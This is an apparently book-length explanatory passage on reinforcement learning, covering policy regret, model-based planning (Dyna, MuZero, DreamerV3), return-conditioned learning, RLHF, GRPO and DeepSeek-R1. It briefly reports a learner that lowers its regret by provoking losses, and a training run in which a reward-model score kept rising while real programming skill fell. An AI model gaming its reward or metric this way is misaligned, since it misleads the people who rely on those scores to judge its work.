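An online learner learns from the losses its own choices produce, so it isn't limited by an expert. The weakness of online learning is the way researchers usually measure success. Suppose a learner chooses an action and receives a loss between 0 and 1 in each of T rounds. Standard regret, the measure introduced earlier, compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single action over the same sequence of rounds.

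This comparison makes sense for a weather forecaster, because a different forecast yesterday wouldn't have changed today's weather. It also allows strong guarantees. For example, the EXP3 algorithm receives only the loss of the action it chose, yet with two actions its expected regret over a million rounds is at most about 3,100, or 0.003 per round.

The comparison fails when actions affect later losses. Suppose the loss in the first round is 0 for either action. Choosing A in that round makes every later loss 1, whatever the learner does next, while choosing B makes every later loss 0. A learner that starts with A has a total loss of T − 1 over T rounds. Standard regret compares this total with the loss from choosing B in every round, but calculates each round's loss using the learner's actual earlier actions. Those actions begin with A, so the alternative's total loss is also T − 1 and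 the regret is zero, even though starting with B would have given a total loss of 0.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, note that an algorithm could even achieve low regret by provoking high losses, in which case it is only "learning how to make its competitors look bad". If it finds an action that always makes the next round's loss 1, it can repeat that action forever. Its total loss is then very high, but its regret is low because every alternative in the comparison also has a very high loss.

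### Policy regret

They proposed a different comparison, called policy regret. Let fₜ be the loss in round t, which may depend on all the actions so far, written x₁ to xₜ. For a fixed alternative action y:

standard regret = sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − sum of fₜ(y, …, y, y)

In both cases, y is the action that makes the second sum smallest. Policy regret replaces the whole history with y, so it compares the learner's loss with the loss the learner would have had if it had chosen y from the beginning. In the example with A and B, the learner's policy regret is T − 1.

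Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can keep policy regret low in every environment. With two actions, any learner chooses one of them first with a probability of at least one half. An environment can impose a loss of 1 in every round after that action, whatever the learner does next, so the expected policy regret over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/2. An RL agent with only one attempt would face the same problem. The agent in the two-step task can learn from choosing QUICK because it returns to START for another attempt.

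Learning becomes possible if the environment has a limited memory, so that a loss depends only on the current action and the previous m. Suppose an athlete chooses each day between training and resting, with these losses:

| Yesterday | Loss from training today | Loss from resting today |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Rested | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Whatever happened yesterday, resting today gives a loss 0.2 lower than training today. A learner with low standard regret therefore ends up resting almost every day and loses about 0.8 per day, whereas it would lose only 0.4 per day if it trained every day.

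Arora and colleagues solve this by repeating each chosen action for a batch of rounds and giving the learning algorithm only the average loss. In a batch of 47 training days, the average daily loss is 0.41 even if the athlete rested just before the batch, because the earlier rest affects only the first day. For a batch of rest days, the average is about 0.79. An ordinary bandit algorithm that compares these averages will learn to choose training.

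The policy regret of EXP3 with batches grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. With two actions, a memory of one round and a million rounds, the main term of the bound is about 43,000, or 0.04 per round. This is much weaker than the guarantee of 0.003 per round for standard regret, partly because batching leaves the learner only about 21,000 separate choices.

### How close this comes to reinforcement learning

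When regret counts the consequences of the learner's own actions, as policy regret does, online learning looks much like RL. But Arora and colleagues' basic method competes only with policies that always repeat one action, so it might never learn to prepare first and finish afterwards. An RL agent can choose a different action in each state. An online learner could treat every possible recent history as a state, but with two actions the number of histories doubles with each extra round of memory. Online learning does, however, allow the environment to respond strategically, while RL usually assumes that it follows fixed probabilities.

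In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) applied policy regret to games with states, in which an opponent adapts to the learner's strategy. They showed that a learner can't learn efficiently if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes how it responds over time. Policy regret can grow as slowly as √T if the opponent has limited memory, doesn't change how it responds, and responds similarly to similar strategies.

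*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this to games in which the learner sees only part of the situation, such as a car among drivers who react to how it drives. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. Its policy regret is the gap between the total reward it earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned, given how the opponent would have responded to that policy. Arora proved that this regret grows roughly with √T and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The proof assumes that the opponent has limited memory and responds smoothly to changes in policy, and that the learner's observations soon reveal any important difference in how the world works.

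This is an RL problem with an opponent added. Arora's algorithm solves it by learning to predict how the world works and how the opponent responds, then choosing the policy with the highest reward under the most favourable model that still fits the data. It keeps that policy for a while so that the opponent's reaction can settle, but drops it as soon as new observations contradict the model.

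## 1990 to 2025: acting on learned predictions

Arora's algorithm is one program that acts on learned predictions. Researchers have built such programs in two main ways. Some programs plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Others predict the action itself, after learning from records of past attempts which action usually came before a high return.

### Dyna: practising inside a learned model

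In 1990 Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna, a design for agents that learn from both real and simulated steps. The version based on Q-learning repeats this loop:

1. Take an action in the real environment and observe the reward and the next state.
2. Update the value of that action.
3. Update the model so that it predicts what just happened.
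4. Pick a state and an action, let the model supply the reward and the next state, and update the value as if the step were real. Do this k times.

Suppose an agent has made two practice attempts at the two-step task. In the first, it chose PREPARE and then STOP. The second began at READY, where it chose FINISH and received 5. It has never chosen PREPARE and FINISH in the same attempt. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all values initially 0, these real steps leave PREPARE at 0 and raise FINISH to 2.5. But the model now contains both steps. A simulated FINISH raises its value to 3.75, and a simulated PREPARE then raises PREPARE's value to 0.5 × 0.9 × 3.75, or about 1.69. QUICK is worth only 1, so the agent already prefers PREPARE, and more simulated steps bring PREPARE's value towards 4.5. Plain Q-learning could also combine the two experiences, but only by choosing PREPARE again in the real environment.

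Sutton tested a Dyna agent, based on an actor and a critic, in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. Without simulated steps, each trip taught the agent only one more step of the route, counting back from the goal. With 100 simulated steps for each real one, it usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip.

A learned model can also go out of date. In one test, Sutton blocked the short route through a maze after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The Q-learning versions of Dyna found the longer route after about 800 more steps, while the actor-critic version earned almost no further reward. In another test, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps and the old route stayed open. Only an agent with a bonus for actions it hadn't tried recently found the shortcut. The others were planning with a model that didn't include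 the shortcut, so they had no reason to look for it. The bonus slightly reduced the agent's reward before the maze changed.

### How small errors grow over a long plan

Small errors in a model's predictions for each step can compound into a large error over a long plan. Suppose getting from START to READY takes n steps instead of one. Each step succeeds 95% of the time, but the agent's model predicts 99%. A failure ends the episode with no reward. The table compares the plan's predicted and true values, without discounting.

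| Steps to READY | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 4.52 | 2.99 |
| 50 | 3.03 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

If the plan takes between 32 and 160 steps, the planner chooses PREPARE even though QUICK, which gives a reward of 1, is better. Planning can also worsen the effect of model errors by favouring whichever plan's value the model overestimates most, much as the "max" in Q-learning favours overestimated actions.

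An agent can limit the effect of errors in its learned model by simulating only a few steps and using a value function to estimate the rewards after them. Errors in the value function then matter more, but they don't multiply with each simulated step the way the model's errors do.

### MuZero: predicting only what the search uses

AlphaGo Zero's search needed the exact rules of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, which uses a learned model instead. They point out that the errors of a model built separately from the planner may compound during planning, so they trained MuZero's model to predict only the quantities that its search needs.

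MuZero has three parts. The first converts recent observations, such as an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the return. A tree search chains these parts together to examine sequences of moves that the program has never played.

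During training, the program takes a position from a recorded game and gives the model the next five actions. It then adjusts all three parts so that the model's predictions match the recorded rewards, the move probabilities that the search produced, and the return. The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. In the two-step task, the hidden state for READY would only have to encode that FINISH gives a reward of 5 and STOP gives 0. Such a model is efficient, but if the designer later changed the goal, it might lack information that the new goal requires.

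MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, which, like its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules. Its median score on 57 Atari games was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the best previous method, which used no model, in 42 of the games.

Planning helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero's search matched one that used the true rules, even when both had ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, longer searches improved play only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may have been less accurate. But MuZero also played Atari well with almost no search, perhaps because its policy had already learned what earlier searches had found.

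### DreamerV3: diamonds in *Minecraft*

DreamerV3 plans during training and does not look ahead when it acts in the real environment. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its three networks, a world model, an actor and a critic, which learn at the same time. The world model covers the whole environment. It compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. Starting from a moment in the agent's real experience, the actor chooses actions for 16 steps inside the world model, and the critic estimates the return beyond them. The actor learns from these simulated steps with a REINFORCE update.

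Hafner and colleagues tested whether DreamerV3 could find a diamond in *Minecraft*, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The player has to collect wood, craft a series of tools and dig deep underground, in a world that changes every episode. The agent received +1 the first time it reached each of 12 milestones, from a log to the diamond, and small rewards and penalties for gaining and losing health. An episode could last 36,000 steps. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, each using one graphics processor for nine days. PPO and two other methods without a world model got as far as an iron pickaxe, the last milestone before the diamond, but never found a diamond.

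DreamerV3 found diamonds in every training run but not in every episode, and *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that it solves the task only occasionally. The set-up made the task easier by letting the agent craft with a single action and break blocks much faster than in the normal game, where a player has to hold down a button for hundreds of steps. Hafner and colleagues put the chance of doing that by random choice at about 1 in 10^560. The milestones divided the long task into shorter ones, as the achievements do in Craftax. Each simulation covers only 16 steps, so the critic has to carry the value of a diamond back to the decision to gather wood. The discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps.

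In a further experiment on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues removed different learning signals from the world model's training. The model normally learns its internal representations both by reconstructing images and by predicting rewards and values. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, so the agent learned most of what it knew about its surroundings without using reward.

The actor still needs predicted rewards to choose between actions. If a designer changed the reward for FINISH from 5 to −5, a world model of the two-step task could keep all its predictions about which state follows each action, but a planner using it would now choose QUICK.

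An agent can learn from experience other than its own. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4, a 2025 successor that trains for the diamond task entirely on a fixed set of recordings. The paper justifies this approach by noting that half-trained policies are often too dangerous to test on physical robots. Dreamer 4 also uses ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, and an experienced player needs about 24,000 of them to reach a diamond.

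### The Decision Transformer: asking for a high return

The second approach, return-conditioned learning, needs no planner. An engineer labels each step of a recorded attempt with the rewards that came after it, then trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state and the label. To use the network, the engineer sets the label to the return they want.

In the two-step task without discounting, START has the label 1 in the records if the person then chose QUICK, 5 if they chose PREPARE and FINISH, and 0 if they chose PREPARE and STOP. If the target return at START is 5, the network outputs PREPARE, because only attempts that began with PREPARE had a return of 5. PREPARE gives no reward, so the target stays at 5, and the network outputs FINISH at READY. This works even if most people in the records chose QUICK.

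*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea with a transformer, the type of neural network that language models use to predict text. The program reads a sequence of target returns, states and actions, and predicts the next action. After each step, it lowers the target return by the reward received. It uses no TD learning or discounting.

They compared it with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns from stored records and keeps its value estimates deliberately low, and with two forms of behaviour cloning. In the table, a score of 100 is the level of an expert program on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and of a professional player on Pong. In Key-to-Door, the agent must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. The figures for this task are success rates after training on 10,000 random attempts.

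| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Copying all records | Copying the best records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, frequent rewards | 107.6 | 111.0 | 59.9 | 102.6 |
| Hopper, one reward at the end | 107.3 | 9.0 | 59.9 | 102.6 |
| Key-to-Door | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 95.1% |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 72.7 |

CQL failed when the reward came late, but the Decision Transformer performed almost as well as before. This is a success for supervised learning on delayed results, though the method still depends on reward, because its labels are sums of rewards. The comparison also tests only one kind of RL. CQL has to pass a reward back through its estimates, whereas REINFORCE, like the Decision Transformer, uses the full return.

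Copying only the best recorded attempts worked about as well as the Decision Transformer in several tasks. In Pong, where the program had only 1% of another agent's recorded experience, discarding the poorer attempts left too little to learn from, and the Decision Transformer benefited from using all the attempts.

### When a high return was luck

Suppose an agent can choose SAFE, which always pays 4, or RISKY, which pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise −5. RISKY's average is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. If the records contain equal numbers of both choices, the probability that the recorded action was RISKY, given a return of 10, is

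(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

An engineer who asks for 10 therefore gets RISKY every time, and loses 3.5 on average. More records would not change this, because everyone who receives 10 has chosen RISKY. Asking for 4 would produce SAFE, but the engineer would have to know that 4 is the highest return the agent can reliably get.

A program can do badly even when given the right target. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the records contain both actions equally often, a third of the attempts that received 1 got it by luck from the second action. A program given 1 as its target therefore chooses the second action a third of the time and averages about −0.17.

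Paster and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a program of this kind can reliably reach a target only if knowing that an attempt reached the target gives no extra information about how the environment responded. A return of 10 does not meet this condition, because it shows that the gamble succeeded.

Their remedy, ESPER, groups attempts by what the agent did, not by how lucky it was, and then labels each attempt with its group's average return. In the example, RISKY attempts would get the label −3.5 and SAFE attempts 4, so asking for the highest label would select SAFE. The new label is close to an action value, the quantity that Q-learning estimates.

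They tested ESPER on three tasks in which chance matters. The best possible average score is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| *2048* | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Most earlier tests had used simulated robots and Atari games, where chance plays little part, so they couldn't expose the problem.

### When nobody in the records did the whole task well

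Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, set out conditions under which the method succeeds. For tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and with unlimited data, they proved that

target return − average return achieved ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

Here ε is the largest chance that an action does not have its usual result, and α is the share of recorded attempts that reached the target. The target must also fall by the amount of each reward received. If every action always has its usual result, ε is 0 and the program achieves any target that appears in the records.

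The condition on α can be very hard to meet. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a task with no randomness in which a target high enough to favour the better first action appears in fewer than one in 10^(H/2) records. For a task of H = 20 steps, that is fewer than one in ten billion. Q-learning and related methods need examples of each good step, but the examples can come from different attempts.

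If the records contain only the two practice attempts from the Dyna example and an attempt with QUICK, the highest return from START is 1. A return-conditioned program asked for that return therefore chooses QUICK. It never joins PREPARE to FINISH, because no record does. The program lacks the ability to combine parts of different records, which researchers call stitching.

TD methods did much better than return-conditioned ones in tests on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where success required stitching. The Decision Transformer did best on a task that involved manipulating a pen with a robotic hand, learned from only 25 human demonstrations. The demonstrations were already good but left many situations uncovered, which made one of the TD methods highly unstable.

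Later researchers tried to add stitching. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier fix that first trains a Q-function and then uses it to correct the labels. The paper's own method doesn't need a Q-function. It learns the highest return that any record achieved from each state and uses that return as its target, updating it at every step, so the program can switch to a better record partway through. In the example above, it would still choose QUICK at START, where the best recorded return is 1. A version that considers more steps at once provably finds the best policy that the records support, but it does much of what dynamic programming does.

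This repair doesn't deal with chance, because the highest recorded return in the gambling example is still 10. Choosing the target also remains difficult. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that a target too high or too low generally harms the Decision Transformer's performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists the problems with chance and coverage as fundamental limits.

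### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

A program that predicts actions can go wrong even when nobody asks it for a particular return. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A program trained on records of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

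Now the program has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It opens box 1 with probability one half, as the expert did across the records. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because it depended on the prize's location. The program treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence, so it predicts a prize with certainty when the true chance is one half.

Over many steps, this mistake can stop a program from learning. Ortega and colleagues modelled a bandit problem with five levers. The best lever pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the program pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as an expert's choice, the probability that lever 3 is best rises from 20% to

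(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

If the program uses only the result of the pull, the probability falls to about 8%. In three runs of 20 pulls each, the program that counted its own choices as evidence mostly pulled the same wrong lever in two of them. The program that learned only from the results came to favour the best lever in all three.

Ortega and colleagues argue that asking for a return creates the same problem. When an engineer asks for a return of 10, the program calculates as if someone had already observed it, and so as if the hidden facts were favourable.

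The error disappears if the program can see everything that influenced the expert, and it may be negligible if the observations reveal most of it. Otherwise, an expert who knows the hidden facts can say what to do next after each of the program's own actions, as in DAgger. Ortega and colleagues showed that this trains the program to treat its actions correctly. In general, no number of fixed recordings is enough without assumptions about what the expert knew.

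### Is RL just supervised learning on selected data?

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, argue that much of RL consists of finding good data and then copying it. Their argument starts from an inequality. Let q be any way of distributing weight over possible attempts, and let R be an attempt's return, which must be positive. Then

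log(average return of the policy) ≥ average under q of log R − distance from q to the policy

The "distance" measures how far q departs from the attempts that the policy would produce. An agent can raise the right-hand side by alternating between two steps. In the first, it keeps q fixed and changes the policy, which is exactly behaviour cloning on the attempts that q favours. In the second, it keeps the policy fixed and changes q, and the best choice is to weight each of the policy's attempts by its return.

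In the two-step task, an agent that chooses at random picks QUICK in half of its attempts, for a return of 1, and PREPARE followed by FINISH in a quarter, for a return of 4.5. Each attempt is weighted by its return, so attempts that end in STOP get no weight. Copying the weighted attempts raises the probability of PREPARE to 1.125/1.625, or 69%. A second round of copying, using new attempts, raises it to 91%. REINFORCE has a similar form, because it multiplies the update for copying an action by the return.

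However, what the agent learns depends on how it selects the attempts it copies. Suppose it tries RISKY and SAFE 50 times each, and five of the RISKY attempts return 10. If it keeps only the best 5% of all attempts, it copies only RISKY. If it instead adds 5 to every return, so that none is negative, and weights the attempts by the result, the total weight is 450 for SAFE and 75 for RISKY, so it chooses SAFE 86% of the time. The failed gambles reduce RISKY's share because they add nothing to its total weight.

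The view of Eysenbach and colleagues therefore accurately describes the way many RL algorithms update a policy. It fits less well when an algorithm makes an action less likely after a failure, because ordinary copying has no negative examples. The agent also still has to find the data, which Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge is the hard part. They list how the agent should explore among their open questions.

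## 2017 to 2026: language models trained first on text, then on results

An RL agent has to produce good attempts before it can learn from them. A language model starts RL with a large advantage because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In this first stage, called pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the actual next token more likely. Pretraining is supervised learning in which the text provides its own labels. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) classifies it as imitation learning, because the model learns to write what human authors wrote.

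By 2020 many researchers expected AI to gain most of its abilities by learning to predict. In a 2016 lecture, Yann LeCun had compared intelligence to a cake, with learning to predict as the cake itself, ordinary supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry. He reasoned that prediction gives a learner millions of bits of feedback per example, while a reward occasionally gives a few bits. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models' prediction errors fell smoothly as the models, their data and their computing power grew. The same year OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could translate sentences and add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it separately for those tasks. Predicting a text well can require the skill that produced it, just as a model has to add to reliably predict what follows "48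 + 76 =".

However, a pretrained model predicts what people are likely to write, which may not be the best answer. If most people who discuss a problem online make the same mistake, a model that predicts accurately will repeat it. Similarly, the copier in the two-step task chooses QUICK because that is the choice in most of its examples.

### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to use RL for goals that people recognise but can't express as a formula. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to assign a reward to every step so that its totals matched these choices:

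probability that the person prefers A = e^(total for A) / [e^(total for A) + e^(total for B)]

If A's total is higher by 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The robot then learned by RL from the predicted rewards. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

OpenAI used this method, RL from human feedback (RLHF), to train InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies written by people. People then ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt, and a reward model was trained to predict the rankings. Finally, they used PPO to train the language model on the reward model's scores for its new replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Human evaluators preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion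 parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

The move from robots to chatbots shortened the horizon. Each of the robot's rewards applied to a single moment, and RL added them up over a long attempt. InstructGPT's reward model scored each reply as a whole, so a reply was a one-step choice, which is why Ouyang and colleagues call the set-up a bandit environment.

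Suppose a user asks for help with a contract but doesn't say which country it applies to. Guessing the country, like QUICK, gives the user something at once, while asking, like PREPARE, gives nothing until the next turn. Training never reaches that next turn, so the model learns to ask only if the people comparing the replies foresee that asking will lead to a better answer. Those people then act as a critic, and their guesses limit what the model learns about later outcomes.

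A reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run in which the score from a reward model for helpfulness kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final RL stage.

RLHF made models much better at answering prompts, but did not make them reliable over long tasks. In 2023 programmers built AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which prompted GPT-4 repeatedly to plan and carry out a project. Although GPT-4 had been through RLHF, it often made a small early mistake and failed to correct it, and its work became more and more confused, according to Understanding AI. These failures are only suggestive evidence about training, because the models that later did better also differed in other ways.

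### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same question

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is correct, so training doesn't need a model of what people like. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an RL algorithm for such tasks, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It keeps PPO's clipped update but has no critic. Instead, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and GRPO compares each score with the average:

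advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt. If a successful attempt included a pointless detour, GRPO reinforces the detour as much as the decisive step. If a failed attempt contained nine correct steps and one mistake, GRPO makes all ten less likely. As with REINFORCE, these errors in assigning credit tend to cancel out over many attempts.

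If all four attempts fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage, and the question teaches the model nothing about how to solve it. The same happens if all four succeed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the probability that a group of G independent attempts includes both a success and a failure, when each attempt succeeds with probability p:

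1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

In 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is almost 100% for a question that the model solves half the time, but only 15% for one that it solves 1% of the time. GRPO gives a rare success a large weight, so a single success among 16 attempts has an advantage of +3.87.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for leaving out the critic. A critic is usually about as large as the model it evaluates, so it adds considerably to the computation and memory needed for training. It also has to predict the final result from a partial solution, which is hard when the model may later notice an error and start again. In a test on mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95, a setting that depends partly on the critic's forecasts. PPO did nearly as well as GRPO when λ was 1, a setting that uses the full result, which is a noisier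 signal.

### DeepSeek-R1: reward for a correct answer

DeepSeek used GRPO to test whether a model could learn to reason without a training stage on example solutions. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and called the result R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, but did not score the reasoning itself.

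At each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Attempts could be up to 32,768 tokens long until DeepSeek doubled the limit after step 8,200. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors, and DeepSeek estimated its cost at $202,000, not counting pretraining.

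The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Like PREPARE in the two-step task, checking earns no immediate reward but makes the later reward more likely. GRPO doesn't discount the reward, so a check near the start of a long solution can get as much credit as the final line.

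DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematical reasoning, along with web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. To address the concern that the gains from RL depended on copying the reasoning style of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, DeepSeek also used RL to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. It then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that its developers had tuned to follow instructions. This makes it less likely that the gains depended on copying o1, but the model had still learned mathematics from human text.

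R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek alternated between supervised learning and RL, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, applied RL, and used the resulting model to generate many solutions. It then did supervised training on about 600,000 of the correct ones and 200,000 examples of other kinds of work, and finished with more RL. The next table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained more conventionally from the same base model.

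| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |

R1-Zero improved greatly at the kind of task its reward measured. But that reward covered little besides correctness, so R1-Zero scored lower on instruction following than the base model (58.6%).

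DeepSeek also compared RL with distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, using the smaller model Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of RL, and 72.6% when it was instead trained by supervised learning on the 800,000 examples prepared for R1. Distillation was far more effective for this model, but RL had helped to produce the better reasoner it learned from.

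The distilled model learned to write long solutions by imitation alone, although Understanding AI argues that o1 needed RL because a pure imitator's errors would have compounded as its reasoning grew longer. The distilled model's examples included mistakes followed by corrections, which the kart driver's perfect laps lacked. Whether errors compound therefore seems to depend on which examples a model copies, as well as on whether it copies.

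### How little one result tells the model

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit of information on average, when success and failure are equally likely, and about 0.08 bits when the success rate is 1%. At that rate a success provides 6.6 bits, but 99 in 100 attempts fail, as expected, and provide almost no information.

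Text provides much more information per token than a pass-or-fail score does. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model can gain at most 16 bits from each token early in pretraining. This falls to about 3 bits for most of pretraining, once the model can predict much of the text. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text provide 30,000 bits, while an attempt of the same length that receives a single pass-or-fail score provides at most 1 bit. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that attempts can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that generating a token costs much more than reading one.

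On these figures, the correctness scores for R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts contained at most 5.3 million bits of information, less than a megabyte. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 44 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. The training text therefore contained roughly 8 million times as much information as the correctness scores, yet the RL stage raised the model's AIME score fivefold.

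One answer to this puzzle is that selecting a skill takes far less information than building it. If pretraining has given a model 1,000 ways to approach a problem, 10 bits are enough to identify the best one. The model also writes the solution itself, so the score only has to indicate whether to make that solution more or less likely. Pretraining also helps by raising the success rate. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, which was R1-Zero's starting level on AIME, a group of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of including both a success and a failure.

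*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this reply. Du and colleagues separated the internal activity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model into thousands of features, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, and tracked them during RL on mathematics. Only about ten changed substantially, and the ones that grew stronger mostly concerned arithmetic symbols, formatting and the start of a new step. When they strengthened those features in the original model, it recovered about 80% of the improvement from RL.

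Much of that improvement was in formatting. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share correct in any format changed much less. Few bits were enough here partly because the model had little to learn. In a longer run of 2,000 further steps, the share correct in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so RL eventually improved the reasoning too.

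### New ability or greater reliability

If RL mainly selects among existing skills, the base model might be able to solve every problem that the trained model solves, given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A higher pass@1 after training means the model is more reliable, while a higher pass@256 suggests it can reach solutions it previously could not.

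Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the RL models used. Distillation did add new patterns of reasoning.

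A made-up example with two problems shows how one model can be both more reliable and narrower:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

RL has concentrated on the approach that works for A and lost the one that occasionally worked for B. AlphaGo's RL network narrowed its choice of moves in the same way.

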